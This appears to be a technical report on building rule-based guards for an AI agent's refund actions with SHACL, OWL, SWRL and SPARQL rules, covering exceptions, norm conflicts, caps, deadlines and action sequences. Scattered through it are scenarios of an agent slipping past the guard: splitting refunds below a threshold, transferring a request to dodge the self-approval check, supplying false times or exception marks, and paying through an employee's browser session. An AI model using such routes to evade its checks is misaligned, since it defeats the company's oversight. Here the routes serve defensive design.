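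Researchers have proposed several meanings, and Pareti and colleagues use a restaurant example to show how two of them differ. A dish is vegetarian if it has at least one ingredient and all its ingredients are vegetarian. An ingredient is vegetarian if it belongs to at least one vegetarian dish. The shapes require the daily special to be vegetarian, and the graph's only triple lists chicken as an ingredient of the daily special.

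Two sets of verdicts are consistent with these definitions, one in which the dish and the chicken are both vegetarian and one in which neither is. Under the *brave* reading, a graph is valid if at least one consistent set of verdicts meets the targets, so the chicken dish passes. Under the *cautious* reading, every consistent set must meet them, so the dish fails.

The same pattern can easily arise in access control. Suppose a manager may approve refunds if the finance director, or another manager who may approve refunds, has delegated that power to them. If managers Kim and Lee have delegated to each other and the director has delegated to neither, both may approve refunds under the brave reading. A guard needs the cautious reading, but the standard does not guarantee that reading.

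Combining recursion with negation can rule out a consistent yes-or-no verdict. Pareti and colleagues consider a shape defined as its own negation, so that a node conforms to it exactly when it does not. If a reading requires a yes-or-no verdict for every node, this shape makes every non-empty graph invalid, even though the shape has no targets. Readings that allow "undefined" as a verdict avoid the problem. For shapes without recursion, all four readings that Pareti and colleagues study give the same result.

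A shape can often use a path of any length instead of recursion. To check delegation, it follows *delegatesTo* backwards from the approver for one or more steps and requires the finance director to be among the people it reaches. Kim and Lee fail this check. But a SHACL path cannot test the people along the way, so it cannot also require that everyone in the chain still works for the company.

### Comparing policies with an OWL reasoner

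OWL reasoners routinely check satisfiability and containment, because OWL defines truth over all models. Testing whether one class is a subclass of another is a containment check. OWL 2 DL, the version of OWL that W3C restricted to keep reasoning decidable, guarantees a result for every such check.

Reasoning in OWL 2 DL is N2ExpTime-complete, which means that the worst-case time grows with input size n like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, even for a procedure that may guess. For n = 10, this number has 309 digits. Measured times on real ontologies are usually far below this bound, but a designer cannot rely on that for an ontology that changes every week.

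W3C also defined three smaller versions of OWL 2, called profiles, in which basic reasoning takes polynomial time. None of them allows a numeric range such as "over 500", so the guard's software has to compare the amount itself and label the refund as large. With that done, each profile can express part of the refund policy:

| Statement | EL | QL | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every large refund has some manager as approver | yes | yes | no |
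| Nobody both approves and requests the same refund | no | yes | yes |
| A refund with a manager as approver is an approved refund | yes | no | yes |

RL is probably the best match for a guard. It cannot express the first statement, but a guard that looks for proof of approval must omit that axiom anyway. RL can express the third statement, which such a proof needs.

Engineers can also use an OWL reasoner to compare SHACL policies. Pareti and colleagues obtain the ExpTime bound by matching the base fragment of SHACL with a description logic, the kind of logic OWL is based on. OWL's open-world reading makes it poor at detecting missing approvals, but it suits this task because containment concerns every graph that could arise. The reasoner looks for a possible situation in which a refund passes Tuesday's policy and fails Monday's. The engineer has to state that different names refer to different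 things. The reasoner also allows infinite models, so it may occasionally report a difference that no finite set of records could produce.

### Conditions that join two branches

An OWL class expression describes a thing by following its properties outwards, like the branches of a tree. It can describe refunds that have a manager as approver and a salesperson as requester. It cannot describe refunds in which the approver and the requester are the same person, because two branches would have to end at the same point:

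{ r : ∃p. approvedBy(r, p) ∧ requestedBy(r, p) }

The OWL version of the refund policy forbids self-approval for small refunds too, because limiting the ban to large refunds would require the class that OWL cannot describe.

SHACL handles this case with *sh:disjoint*, but it has a similar limit with longer paths. Suppose an order can contain goods from several departments, and the company wants an approver from each of them. Every department that the checker reaches through *forOrder* and then *department* must also be one that it reaches through *approvedBy* and then *department*. In the 2017 standard, *sh:equals* and *sh:disjoint* compare a path with a single property, so they cannot compare these two paths. Pluskiewicz (2025), in *sh:equals*, a feature request to the working group, asked for paths on both sides. W3C has since adopted the idea in the 1.2 draft, which also lists a new constraint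 that fits this rule exactly:

```
sh:property [
  sh:path     ( ex:forOrder ex:department ) ;
  sh:subsetOf ( ex:approvedBy ex:department ) ] .
```

A guard can get around both limits today if it gives every proposed action the same name, such as *ex:currentAction*. A condition can then follow one branch to its end and return to the action along the other. In OWL, this expression describes anything that has the current action's requester as an approver:

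```
approvedBy some (inverse requestedBy value ex:currentAction)
```

The ontology can state that the current action does not belong to this class if it is a large refund, and small refunds are then exempt. The department rule works in the same way under the 2017 version of SHACL:

```
sh:property [
  sh:path ( ex:forOrder ex:department ) ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ( [ sh:inversePath ex:department ]
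              [ sh:inversePath ex:approvedBy ] ) ;
    sh:hasValue ex:currentAction ] ] .
```

For each department on the order, the checker goes back to the people in that department, then to everything they have approved. The current action must be among the results. This version needs only sequence paths and a fixed name, so it belongs to the first row of the map, where comparing policies takes the least computation. It works only for the action under review, so a company that wants to audit a year of past refunds with the same rule needs the new constraint or a language with variables.

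### Rules over named individuals

SWRL, which W3C published as a proposal in 2004 and never made a standard, adds such variables to OWL in the form of if-then rules. A variable that occurs twice joins two branches:

approvedBy(?r, ?p) ∧ requestedBy(?r, ?p) → SelfApproved(?r)

The price is decidability, and the tiling puzzle again shows why. OWL can already state that every cell has a tile, a neighbour to the right and a neighbour above, and that adjacent tiles match. What it cannot state is that the two routes around a square meet. One SWRL rule is enough for that:

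right(?a, ?b) ∧ up(?b, ?c) ∧ up(?a, ?d) ∧ right(?d, ?e) → sameAs(?c, ?e)

A reasoner that could always decide whether this ontology is free of contradictions could solve the puzzle for any set of tiles.

The rule is so powerful because it applies to everything the axioms require to exist, including infinitely many unnamed cells. Reasoning becomes decidable again if the variables can stand only for individuals named in the ontology or the data. Researchers call such rules DL-safe. There are finitely many names, so a reasoner can in principle replace each rule with all its instances, each a statement about particular individuals. With n names, a rule with v variables has nᵛ instances. The tiling rule has five variables, so 1,000 names would give it 10¹⁵ instances, and practical reasoners have to avoid listing them all.

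This restriction is also useful in a guard. For example, an ontology might state that every large refund has been approved by a manager, and a rule might authorise any refund that a manager approved. If a large refund has no approval on record, the reasoner still infers that some unnamed manager approved it, so an unrestricted rule would authorise the payment. A DL-safe rule would not, because it applies only to individuals named in the data, and the inferred manager might not be one of them.

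An author could easily miss one exception. If the ontology also states that Kim and Lee are the only managers, then the approver must be one of them. Because both have names, the rule authorises the refund whichever of them it was, so the reasoner concludes that the refund is authorised even though neither approved it.

### Negation in W3C's rule language

W3C is developing a rule language of its own for RDF. The draft of February 2026, W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Rules* (2026), has since become W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 RL* (2026), which appeared on 26 November. A processor applies the rules to a graph, adds the triples they produce, and repeats this until nothing new follows. Unlike SHACL shapes, these rules may be recursive. Two of them can handle delegation, including the requirement that everyone who delegates still works for the company:

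```
RULE { ?y rdf:type ex:Approver }
WHERE { ex:director ex:delegatesTo ?y }

RULE { ?y rdf:type ex:Approver }
WHERE { ?x rdf:type ex:Approver .
        ?x rdf:type ex:CurrentEmployee .
        ?x ex:delegatesTo ?y }
```

If Kim and Lee have delegated only to each other, neither becomes an approver, because the processor adds a triple only when triples already in the graph support it. The guard can run these rules first and then check the result against a non-recursive shape.

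Negation complicates this because the result could depend on the order of the rules. A rule can contain a NOT pattern, which succeeds when the processor finds no match. W3C calls this negation as failure. Suppose one rule automatically approves a refund unless it has been escalated, and another escalates a refund unless it has been automatically approved. Whichever rule runs first prevents the other from applying.

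W3C's solution is stratification, which sorts the rules into layers. A rule with a NOT pattern goes in a higher layer and runs only after every rule that could produce a match has finished. This is impossible if the rules depend on each other in a circle that passes through a NOT, as the two refund rules do, and the specification defines no outcome for such rule sets. The February draft requires that there be "no NOT used in any rule that transitively depends on itself". The vegetarian dish example also fails this condition, because "all its ingredients are vegetarian" means that no ingredient is not vegetarian, and whether an ingredient is vegetarian depends on the dish.

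The November draft extends the restriction to rules that count or sum and to rules that create new values or nodes. Each such rule runs exactly once, after everything it depends on. Without this limit, a rule that gives every refund a follow-up refund could run forever. In the February draft, W3C promised "a single, well-defined outcome", and it now promises that the outcome will also be finite.

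The layers depend only on the rules, not the data, so a company can test the condition each time somebody edits the policy, before the agent proposes anything. The test is fast because it only checks for cycles in a graph with one node per rule. A guard should not load a rule set that fails the test.

The new language is a form of Datalog, a rule language from database research. Researchers have known since the 1980s that containment of recursive Datalog programs, meaning whether one program's results always include another's, is undecidable even without negation. A company that moves its delegation policy from paths to recursive rules can express more and still check every refund, but it no longer has a general method for proving that an edit to those rules permits nothing new.

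## Encoding studies of exceptions, conflicts and duties to repair

Suppose the company exempts hospitals from the rule that refunds over 500 dollars need a manager's approval, then later suspends the exemption for hospitals with unpaid bills. An 800-dollar refund to a hospital then needs approval only if the hospital has unpaid bills. Logicians call a rule *defeasible* if an exception or a stronger rule can override it.

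One author could write all of this as a single condition, but in many companies the finance team writes the general rule, the sales team agrees to the exemption, and the credit department suspends it months later. Each team wants to add its own rule and state which rule it overrides, without rewriting the others' rules. Statutes and contracts also grow this way, and much of the research on encoding such rules comes from law.

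### Exceptions in OWL

OWL is *monotonic*, which means that adding a statement never withdraws a conclusion. If φ follows from a set of statements K, it also follows from K ∪ {ψ}, whatever ψ is. The obvious way to write an exception therefore fails:

```
LargeRefund    ⊑  NeedsApproval
HospitalRefund ⊑ ¬NeedsApproval
```

Both axioms apply to a large refund to a hospital, so the reasoner finds a contradiction where the author intended an exception. The usual repair is to write the exception into the general rule:

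```
LargeRefund ⊓ ¬HospitalRefund ⊑ NeedsApproval
```

This removes the contradiction, but the open-world reading weakens the rule. Suppose a directory lists the customer as a bakery. The reasoner can conclude that the refund needs approval only if it proves that the refund does not go to a hospital. For that proof, the ontology must also state that no bakery is a hospital and that each refund has only one customer. Without those statements, a guard that blocks a refund only when the reasoner proves that it needs approval would let this one through.

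OWL handles exceptions better if the guard refuses every action that it cannot prove is permitted. A manager's approval is one ground for authorising a refund, and the customer's being a hospital can be another. This exemption is easy to encode because it only adds conclusions, which monotonic reasoning allows. Exceptions that take a permission away, such as the credit department's rule, are harder. To authorise the refund, the reasoner would have to prove that the hospital has no unpaid bills, which requires a positive record of good credit.

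Published OWL encodings of norms run into similar difficulties. Robaldo's *Towards compliance checking in reified I/O logic via SHACL* describes an ontology in which suppliers must tell consumers their contractual conditions. Suppliers that have done so belong to a special class, and a supplier's compliance is checked by testing whether it belongs to that class. Robaldo objects that it is unclear how to model exceptions this way, and that adding classes for every norm and exception is neither easy nor intuitive.

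Bonatti and colleagues (2020) used OWL 2 to check policies against the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They chose OWL 2 to limit the computation needed for reasoning. They accept that their framework cannot represent norms that stronger norms override, according to *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo and Pozzato, 2024).

Francesconi and Governatori (2023) represent norms with exceptions. According to Robaldo and Pozzato, this encoding uses complements to define subclasses for the cases that fall under an exception, and declares these subclasses disjoint from the class of individuals that comply with the norm. Francesconi has also tested defeasible compliance checking within the decidable profiles of OWL 2, so exceptions need not make reasoning undecidable. The drawback is that the encoding needs extra classes and the negative facts that complements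 require.

### Exceptions in core SHACL

SHACL's closed-world reading removes the need for those negative facts. The exemption and its suspension fit into the original refund shape as a third alternative:

```
[ sh:path ( ex:forOrder ex:customer ) ;
  sh:minCount 1 ;
  sh:class ex:Hospital ;
  sh:property [ sh:path ex:unpaidBill ;
                sh:maxCount 0 ] ]
```

A refund to a hospital passes if the graph lists no unpaid bill, so it also passes if the guard failed to load the bills. Any rule that requires a record to be absent has this weakness.

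Core SHACL can therefore express this policy, but it cannot state that one shape overrides another. A valid graph has to satisfy every shape, so a separate shape for hospitals could only add restrictions. An author can switch a shape off, but only for all refunds. All three teams have to edit the same "or", and somebody has to work out where each new exception belongs.

### A contract with eight norms

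Robaldo, Batsakis and colleagues (2023), in *Compliance checking on first-order knowledge with conflicting and compensatory norms*, kept the rules separate. They encoded a short licence contract in SHACL and in five other formats. Under the contract, a licensor lets a licensee evaluate a product and restricts what the licensee may publish about it. They broke the contract down into three prohibitions, three permissions and two obligations:

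| Norm | Content | Effect on other norms |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | The licensee must not evaluate the product | |
| 1b | With a licence, the licensee may evaluate it | overrides 1a |
| 2a | The licensee must not publish the results | |
| 2b | With the licensor's approval, the licensee may publish them | overrides 2a |
| 2c | A licensee who publishes without approval must remove the results | compensates 2a |
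| 3a | The licensee must not publish comments on the evaluation | |
| 3b | A licensee who may publish the results may publish comments | overrides 3a |
| 4a | A licensee commissioned to do an independent evaluation must publish the results | overrides 2a |

*Compensating* a norm means repairing a breach of it. Francesconi and Governatori's OWL example has six norms, four of which override another norm. It contains no duty to repair a breach and no permission that, like 3b, depends on another permission. Robaldo and colleagues find it unclear how OWL could model either.

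Robaldo and colleagues acknowledge that they added one priority that is not in the contract. If a client commissions an independent evaluation and the licensor withholds approval, Article 2 forbids publication and Article 4 requires it. They gave Article 4 priority. Anyone who encodes a company's policy will probably find similar gaps and should ask the policy's owner to fill them.

Their ontology has classes called Permitted, Prohibited and Obligatory, whose members are individual actions. A separate class, Rexist, contains the actions that really take place. An action can therefore be in the graph, with a verdict attached, before anyone carries it out, which suits a guard well. Article 1 takes two rules, simplified here:

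```
Order 0:  Evaluate(e) ∧ agent(e, x) ∧ theme(e, p)
          ∧ x holds a licence for p
          → Permitted(e) ∧ ExceptionArt1b(e)

Order 1:  Evaluate(e) ∧ agent(e, x) ∧ theme(e, p)
          ∧ not ExceptionArt1b(e)
          → Prohibited(e)
```

The "not" is negation as failure. If the licensee has no licence, the first rule does not apply, and the second marks the evaluation as prohibited. If the licensee has a licence, the first rule adds the exception mark, which blocks the second rule.

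The order matters because the rules only add triples. If the second rule ran first, it would mark every evaluation as prohibited, and no later rule could remove the mark. Whoever writes the rules has to set the order by giving each rule a number. W3C's draft rule language, SPARQL 1.2 RL, sets the order automatically, which would remove this source of error. SPINdle, one of the other programs in the comparison, expresses the same exception as an explicit priority, `Art1b > Art1a`, which lawyers tend to find easier to follow than negation as failure.

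These rules go beyond core SHACL. Each is a SPARQL query wrapped in SHACL's vocabulary and adds triples to the graph, whereas a core constraint only reports violations. W3C described such rules in a Working Group Note, which is not a standard, so a checker can conform to SHACL without running them. Such a checker would never mark an action as prohibited, so a guard that blocks only prohibited actions would allow everything. A safer guard allows an action only if it is marked as permitted and not marked as prohibited. The guard must also discard any exception mark that the agent supplies, since the mark is an ordinary *type* triple.

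A guard that requires a mark of permission would block a publication that the contract requires, because the published rules mark a commissioned publication as obligatory but not as permitted. Norm 3b in Article 3 also depends on the publication being marked as permitted, so a licensee who must publish the results may not comment on them unless the licensor has also approved their publication. One more rule would add the principle from standard deontic logic that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

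### When the exception lacks data

In Article 1 the general rule prohibits and the exception permits, so a missing licence record leads to a refusal. Robaldo encodes a GDPR case that works the other way round. A person's consent makes it lawful to process their data unless they are below their country's minimum age for consent, in which case a parent or guardian has to consent.

The first rule looks up the country's minimum age. The second marks the processing as an exception if the person is younger than that. The third marks the processing as lawful if it has no exception mark. A core SHACL shape then requires all processing to be lawful. This division is useful for a guard because the rules handle the exceptions and the final check is an ordinary constraint.

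But if the graph does not contain the country's minimum age, the second rule cannot apply. Without an exception, the third rule then counts a ten-year-old's consent as valid. As with the fraud check, the remedy is to make the third rule also require that the graph contain a minimum age.

### Duties that follow a violation

Article 2 both prohibits publication and provides for what happens if the licensee publishes anyway. Robaldo and colleagues again use two rules:

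```
Order 2:  Publish(a) ∧ agent(a, x) ∧ theme(a, r)
          ∧ r is the result of an actual evaluation
          ∧ not ExceptionArt2b(a) ∧ not ExceptionArt4a(a)
          → Prohibited(a)

Order 3:  the same conditions ∧ Rexist(a)
          → ∃d. Remove(d) ∧ Obligatory(d) ∧ agent(d, x)
                ∧ theme(d, r) ∧ compensate(d, a)
```

The second rule creates a new node *d* for the duty to remove the results. More rules check compliance. The first of these marks the duty as carried out if the same licensee actually removed the same results. The next records a violation for every prohibited action that took place and every obligatory action that did not, unless someone has compensated for it. A licensee who publishes the results and leaves them online has therefore committed two violations, while one who publishes the results and then removes them has committed none.

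A guard can't rely on these violations, because a proposed action hasn't happened yet and so doesn't count as one. It has to check instead whether the action is marked as prohibited. An agent that plans to publish the results and delete them an hour later is still proposing a prohibited action.

The duty to repair is useful after an action has already broken the rules. Suppose the agent uses an employee's browser session to pay a refund without approval, and the policy requires someone to recall such payments. That payment bypasses the guard, so another program has to apply the rules to the record of completed actions and add every unmet duty to someone's task list.

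That program would need a more careful test than the one in the study. Because the rule requires the same agent, the duty would remain unmet if *agent7* recalled a payment that *agent4* had made. If a licensee publishes the same results in two places, a single removal satisfies both duties. The original contract also gave the licensee 24 hours, but the encoding leaves out time, so a removal last month would satisfy a duty that arose today.

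It can also be hard to prove that someone has not carried out a duty. Robaldo and Pozzato discuss a man who is obliged to pay £3. Under the open-world reading, the police could show that he had not paid only by ruling out cash, cards and every other means of payment. They point out that the law often avoids this problem by requiring people to show that they complied. A rule with negation as failure has the same effect, and this is probably the right convention for a company's agents, which can easily record what they do.

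In an engine that keeps reapplying its rules, a rule like the one for Article 2c would add another duty on every pass. Robaldo and Pozzato prevent this by making the rule apply only if the graph does not already contain such a duty.

### Timings from 2023

Robaldo and colleagues also measured how long each program took to check randomly generated cases, on a PC with a 1.8 GHz processor. The times are in seconds:

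| Program | 10 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clingo | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| DLV2 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| DLV | 0.035 | 0.097 |
| SHACL | 0.091 | 0.148 |
| SPINdle | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| PROLEG | 0.398 | 1.374 |
| Arg2P | 398 | 1,927 |

Clingo, DLV2 and DLV use answer set programming, a form of logic programming designed for hard search problems. Only PROLEG and Arg2P explained their conclusions, and they were also the slowest programs. A guard that uses one of the others has to produce its own explanations, for instance by having each rule record the number of the article it applies.

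The next test kept the number of cases at 10 and copied the rules up to 200 times. SHACL scaled better than DLV2, which had been the fastest program when only the number of cases increased. In the last test, with 200 copies of the rules, SHACL took more than 24 seconds at 100 cases.

Each copy of the rules had its own cases, so the run covered about 20,000 cases at little more than a millisecond each. A guard checks one action at a time, so the long total does not show that a guard would be too slow. The timings also leave out the time needed to convert RDF data for the other programs, a step SHACL does not need.

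The tests are less informative about large policies because every copy of the rules used its own classes, so no rule in one copy could override a rule in another. A real policy with 1,600 norms would have exceptions that apply across departments, which the study did not measure. The software versions also date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking may have changed.

### Conflicts that no priority settles

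Without the priority that Robaldo and colleagues added, the licence contract would both require and forbid the same publication. Robaldo and Pozzato study such conflicts, which logicians call irresolvable because neither norm is stronger than the other. In their example, people must leave a building if there is a fire inside and stay in it if there is a sandstorm outside. If both happen at once, everyone in the building has to break one of the rules.

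Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. One of its axioms is O(p) → ¬O(¬p), so if leaving is obligatory, staying cannot be. Robaldo and Pozzato argue that this is a mistake. A contradiction describes something impossible, such as an animal that is both a dog and a cat. But a fire and a sandstorm can occur together, and a person who then breaks one of the rules has done nothing illogical.

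Dropping the axiom is not enough, because the other axioms then produce what logicians call *deontic explosion*:

1. From O(p) and O(¬p), it follows that O(p ∧ ¬p).
2. In classical logic, p ∧ ¬p implies any statement q.
3. Whatever an obligatory statement implies is also obligatory, so O(q).

One conflict would thus oblige the agent to do everything, including issuing every refund in the system.

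Robaldo and Pozzato avoid this by storing falsehood as data. RDF has no negation, so they add triples about other triples, which can state that a given triple is false. In simplified form, the example goes like this:

```
leave1 is Obligatory                 (the fire)
stay1 is Obligatory                  (the sandstorm)
stay1 is the opposite of leave1
leave1 is Permitted                  (it is obligatory)
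"leave1 is Permitted" is false       (its opposite is obligatory)
```

The graph now contains both a permission and its denial. An OWL reasoner would derive every statement from such a pair, but here they are ordinary triples and nothing else follows from them. In a second version of *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, Robaldo and Pozzato give a rule that detects contradictions but skips permissions and obligations, so a pair like this counts as a conflict rather than a contradiction. A program can then list the conflicts while the rest of the policy still works.

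They follow the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen in distinguishing three kinds of conflict, each of which could arise with refunds:

| Kind | Their example | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | must leave; must not leave | must refund faulty goods; must not pay customers under investigation |
| Unilateral | may leave; must not leave | may refund hospitals without approval; must not pay customers under investigation |
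| Partial | must pay in cash; must pay by card | must refund to the original card; must refund as store credit |

In a unilateral conflict, the guard should refuse the action, since nobody breaks a rule by not using a permission.

A bilateral conflict is harder because the company breaks a rule whatever the guard does. An ordinary SHACL guard would block the refund under the fraud rule. It does not represent the duty to refund faulty goods, so nobody would learn that the company had breached that duty. It would be better to hold the refund and refer the case to a person, along with both rules. The language model should not choose which rule to break, because an email from the customer could influence the choice.

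The company also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody responds. Holding a payment is usually safer, since the company can still pay tomorrow. For an agent that controls the doors of a burning building, refusing to act could be more dangerous than acting, so the fallback should depend on the tool.

Partial conflicts are often easier to find. If one shape requires the original card, another requires store credit, and each refund can have only one method of payment, no refund can satisfy both shapes. A satisfiability check can detect this before the agent starts work.

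However, some conflicts depend on facts outside the policy. Robaldo and Pozzato imagine that drivers must pay £3 at a parking meter and that the government later bans cash payments. The two rules are compatible until someone parks in Sketty, where the meter accepts only cash, so an engineer who compared the rules alone would not find the conflict. A company that bans refunds by bank transfer has the same problem when a customer's card has expired and a transfer is the only way left to send the refund.

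Robaldo and Pozzato want software to report conflicts to legislators, who can then amend the law. A company can handle conflicts between its own rules in a similar way. Whoever decides about a held refund records which rule prevailed and why, and the policy's owner can use that decision to write an exception for future cases.

The guard would then need rules for exceptions as well as conflicts. Robaldo and Pozzato leave priorities out of their ontology and suggest adding them with SHACL rules that contain SPARQL, like those in the licence study. The order of execution would matter here too. If the conflict rules ran before the exception rules, they would report conflicts that an exception settles, and people would waste time on refunds that the policy clearly allows.

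## Encoding deadlines, running totals and sequences of actions

Suppose a customer asks the agent for ten refunds of 450 dollars, each for a different order. The policy requires a manager's approval only above 500 dollars, so the guard allows all ten, and the company pays out 4,500 dollars without a manager's review. The policy needs another rule, such as a limit of 2,000 dollars in refunds per customer within 24 hours. The guard would then allow the first four refunds, which total 1,800 dollars, and block the fifth because it would bring the total to 2,250.

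To apply the cap, the guard has to remember earlier refunds, know what time it is and add up amounts.

### Counting instead of adding

OWL and core SHACL can compare a number with a fixed limit, and they can count, but they cannot add. Counting gets an engineer fairly close. Four refunds of at most 500 dollars can never exceed 2,000, so a shape for the current action could limit each customer to four:

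```
sh:property [
  sh:path ( ex:forOrder ex:customer
            [ sh:inversePath ex:customer ]
            [ sh:inversePath ex:forOrder ] ) ;
  sh:qualifiedValueShape [ sh:class ex:RecentRefund ] ;
  sh:qualifiedMaxCount 4 ] .
```

The path runs from the proposed refund to its order and customer, then back to all of that customer's refunds. Core SHACL has no clock, so the guard's software must label every refund from the past 24 hours as recent, including the proposed one. The shape blocks a fifth refund of 20 dollars, which the cap would allow. It allows four manager-approved refunds of 800 dollars, which the cap would block. An OWL version would also have to state that all the refunds are different.

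Alternatively, the guard's software can calculate the total and attach it to the proposed action. A limit of 2,000 on that number is then easy to write in either language. But someone has to decide whether cancelled refunds and store credit count towards the total, and that decision would be written in program code, where the policy's owner is unlikely to see it.

### Adding in SPARQL

SPARQL can add, and W3C's *SHACL 1.2 SPARQL Extensions* (2026) defines how to put a SPARQL query inside a shape, as the 2017 standard already allowed. Each row that the query returns is a violation:

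```
ex:CapShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetNode ex:currentAction ;
  sh:sparql [
    sh:message "Over 2,000 dollars in 24 hours." ;
    sh:select """
      SELECT $this WHERE {
        $this ex:forOrder/ex:customer ?c ;
              ex:windowStart ?start .
        ?r    a ex:Refund ;
              ex:forOrder/ex:customer ?c ;
              ex:amount ?amount ;
              ex:time ?t .
        FILTER (?t > ?start)
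      }
      GROUP BY $this
      HAVING (SUM(?amount) > 2000) """ ] .
```

The proposed refund is in the graph too, so the sum includes it. The guard writes *windowStart*, the time 24 hours ago, because SPARQL 1.1 does not require engines to subtract a duration from a date. Any closed shape for refunds must list both *windowStart* and the time property.

A query that finds nothing reports no violation, so many mistakes let the refund through. If *windowStart* is missing, the query matches no refunds. If one old amount is stored as text, the sum produces an error, the HAVING condition fails, and the cap no longer applies to that customer. Core constraints should therefore check the amounts and times separately. Support for embedded queries is optional, so a checker that supports only core SHACL may skip the rule. At start-up, the guard should run a test refund that ought to fail.

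### Percentages and missing zeros

Laws contain many rules that depend on totals and dates. Anim, Robaldo and Wyner (2024) encoded Ghana's rules on local staff in the oil industry in *A SHACL-Based Approach for Enhancing Automated Compliance Checking with RDF Data*. In their encoding, at least half of a company's managers must be Ghanaian once it has operated in the country for five years, and at least 70 percent after ten. They argue that OWL cannot express such rules because it has no aggregates, such as counts and sums over the data, and cannot compare dates. Robaldo and Pozzato make the same criticism of the simpler SHACL rules that contain no SPARQL.

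The argument about aggregates is convincing, but not every comparison of dates needs SPARQL. In *On the interplay between validation and inference in SHACL*, Robaldo and Batsakis also point out that OWL has no operators for comparing times, and they use SHACL to reject faulty time data. Anim and colleagues use a SPARQL query to reject periods that end before they start. Core SHACL can do this with *sh:lessThanOrEquals*, because both dates belong to the same node. SPARQL is needed when the dates belong to different nodes, such as an employee's appointment and the company's filing deadline.

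Anim and colleagues tested their rules on two companies with four managers each, using invented employees. One company had three Ghanaian managers, but all had started too recently to count. The counting rule found no match, so it recorded no number, not even zero. The rule that tests for 70 percent needs a number, so it would never have applied, and the company would have passed. They fixed this by adding a rule that records zero where no count exists.

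W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Node Expressions* (2026), still a Working Draft, includes functions for counting and adding in SHACL without writing a query. Knublauch (2026) added an example and a test for a sum function in January. The missing zero can be a problem here too, because in the draft *sparql:plus* returns nothing if one of its inputs is missing. If a customer has no earlier total, adding the new refund to it gives no result, so there is no total to check against an upper limit. The constraint's author can prevent this by supplying zero as a default.

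Equal amounts are another source of error. The draft removes duplicates from the values it collects along a path, so an author who sums ten refunds of 450 dollars this way gets 450 dollars instead of 4,500.

While encoding the law, Anim and colleagues noticed that it sets no minimum time for a manager to have held the post. A company could promote Ghanaian employees the day before it files its report and demote them the day after. They added a six-month minimum and suggested that Ghana's parliament do the same. But their published rule checks only when the appointment began, so a one-day promotion in spring 2022 would still count in January 2023.

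A refund cap that restarts at midnight has a similar loophole. The customer can receive 2,000 dollars at 11:50 p.m. and another 2,000 twenty minutes later. The query above avoids this because it covers the 24 hours before the check.

### What the guard has to remember

If a refund is missing from the history, the total is too low, so the guard allows too much. The guard should therefore write the log itself, and the agent should have no tool that can edit it. Records of refunds made by call-centre staff have to come from the payment system. Numbering the entries helps detect a log that failed to load, because the guard can refuse all refunds if the latest number in the graph differs from the latest number in the log.

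The time has to come from the guard's own clock. If the agent could supply it, a false date could move a refund out of the 24-hour window.

Two simultaneous checks can also let refunds exceed the cap. Suppose a customer has received 1,350 dollars, and two agents each propose a refund of 450. Each check finds a total of 1,800 and passes, but the two payments together bring the total to 2,250. To prevent this, the guard has to check one refund per customer at a time and log it as pending before starting the next check. If the payment fails, the guard removes the entry. If the payment system does not respond, the entry should stay until someone finds out what happened. OWL and SHACL cannot do any of this, so the software around them must.

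The company also has to choose whose refunds to add up. A customer with ten accounts can get around a per-account cap, so a second cap on refunds to each bank account may help.

With a reliable log, core SHACL can express some rules about order. Suppose the agent must look up an order before refunding it. All logged lookups are in the past, so the shape only has to require one:

```
sh:property [
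  sh:path ( ex:forOrder [ sh:inversePath ex:lookedUp ] ) ;
  sh:minCount 1 ] .
```

Comparing two past events is harder. If a manager approves a refund of $600 and the agent then raises it to $900, the approval is still on record. The rule must require the approval to be later than the last change to the amount. Those two times belong to different nodes, so comparing them requires SPARQL.

### Deadlines

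A duty with a deadline requires a check even when the agent does nothing. Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star*, give the example of a doctor who must sign a patient's report within 12 hours of discharge. Each duty has a start s and a deadline d, and its state at time t depends on the log:

| State | Condition |
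|---|---|
| Active | s ≤ t ≤ d |
| Fulfilled | the log contains the act, at a time from s to d |
| Violated | t > d and the log does not contain the act |
| Expired | t > d |

In the test data, the patient leaves at 10:30 and the doctor signs at 12:30, so the duty is fulfilled. After 22:30, the duty is also expired. The prototype takes the time t as an input, so an auditor can also run it for a past date.

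If the doctor signs late, at 23:00, the duty is not fulfilled under the formal definition, but it is not violated either, because the log contains the act. Akaichi and colleagues' algorithm does count a late signature as a violation, which is surely what a hospital would want. Under both the definition and the algorithm, a duty without a deadline can never be violated. A company that tells its agent to "notify the customer" should therefore specify a time limit.

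The prototype attaches times to triples such as (doctor, *sign*, report). This works for a signature but not for a refund cap, because two refunds of the same order by the same agent would share one triple. If their amounts were equal, the graph would store the amount only once. Giving each refund its own node avoids this.

For duties like these, a timer has to run the check. Akaichi and colleagues also describe *preventive* enforcement, which holds back a request until the duties attached to it have been met. A guard could block the agent's next refund, for example, until the agent has notified the previous customer. This works as long as the agent still has requests to make.

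### Predicting what a sequence of actions does

Suppose Kim requests a refund and also approves it. The guard blocks the payment. But the agent can transfer requests to a colleague. If it transfers this one to Lee, the records list Lee as the requester and Kim as the approver, so the guard allows the payment. The transfer and the later payment each complied with the rules when the agent made them.

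To predict this, a program needs to know what each tool changes. Baader, Lutz and colleagues (2005), in *Integrating Description Logics and Action Formalisms*, describe an action by its preconditions and its effects. Effects can depend on conditions, and normally everything the effects do not mention stays the same. In simplified form, the two tools look like this:

```
transfer   before:  requestedBy(refund17, kim)
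           after:   requestedBy(refund17, lee)
                    ¬requestedBy(refund17, kim)

pay        before:  approvedBy(refund17, kim)
                    ¬requestedBy(refund17, kim)
           after:   Paid(refund17)
```

Baader and colleagues study two problems. *Executability* is whether the preconditions of each action will hold when it is time to perform it. *Projection* is whether a given statement will be true after the whole sequence. In the example, *pay* is not executable at first, but *transfer* followed by *pay* is. The answer to the projection problem is that the refund will be paid after that sequence.

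In the paper's example, a UK resident opens a bank account and then applies for child benefit, which requires an account. The bank requires proof of address, and the resident has an electricity contract. The plan works only because the ontology states that such a contract is proof of address. A plan must also work in every situation that fits the known facts. It therefore fails if a precondition isn't known to hold, which suits a guard that refuses by default.

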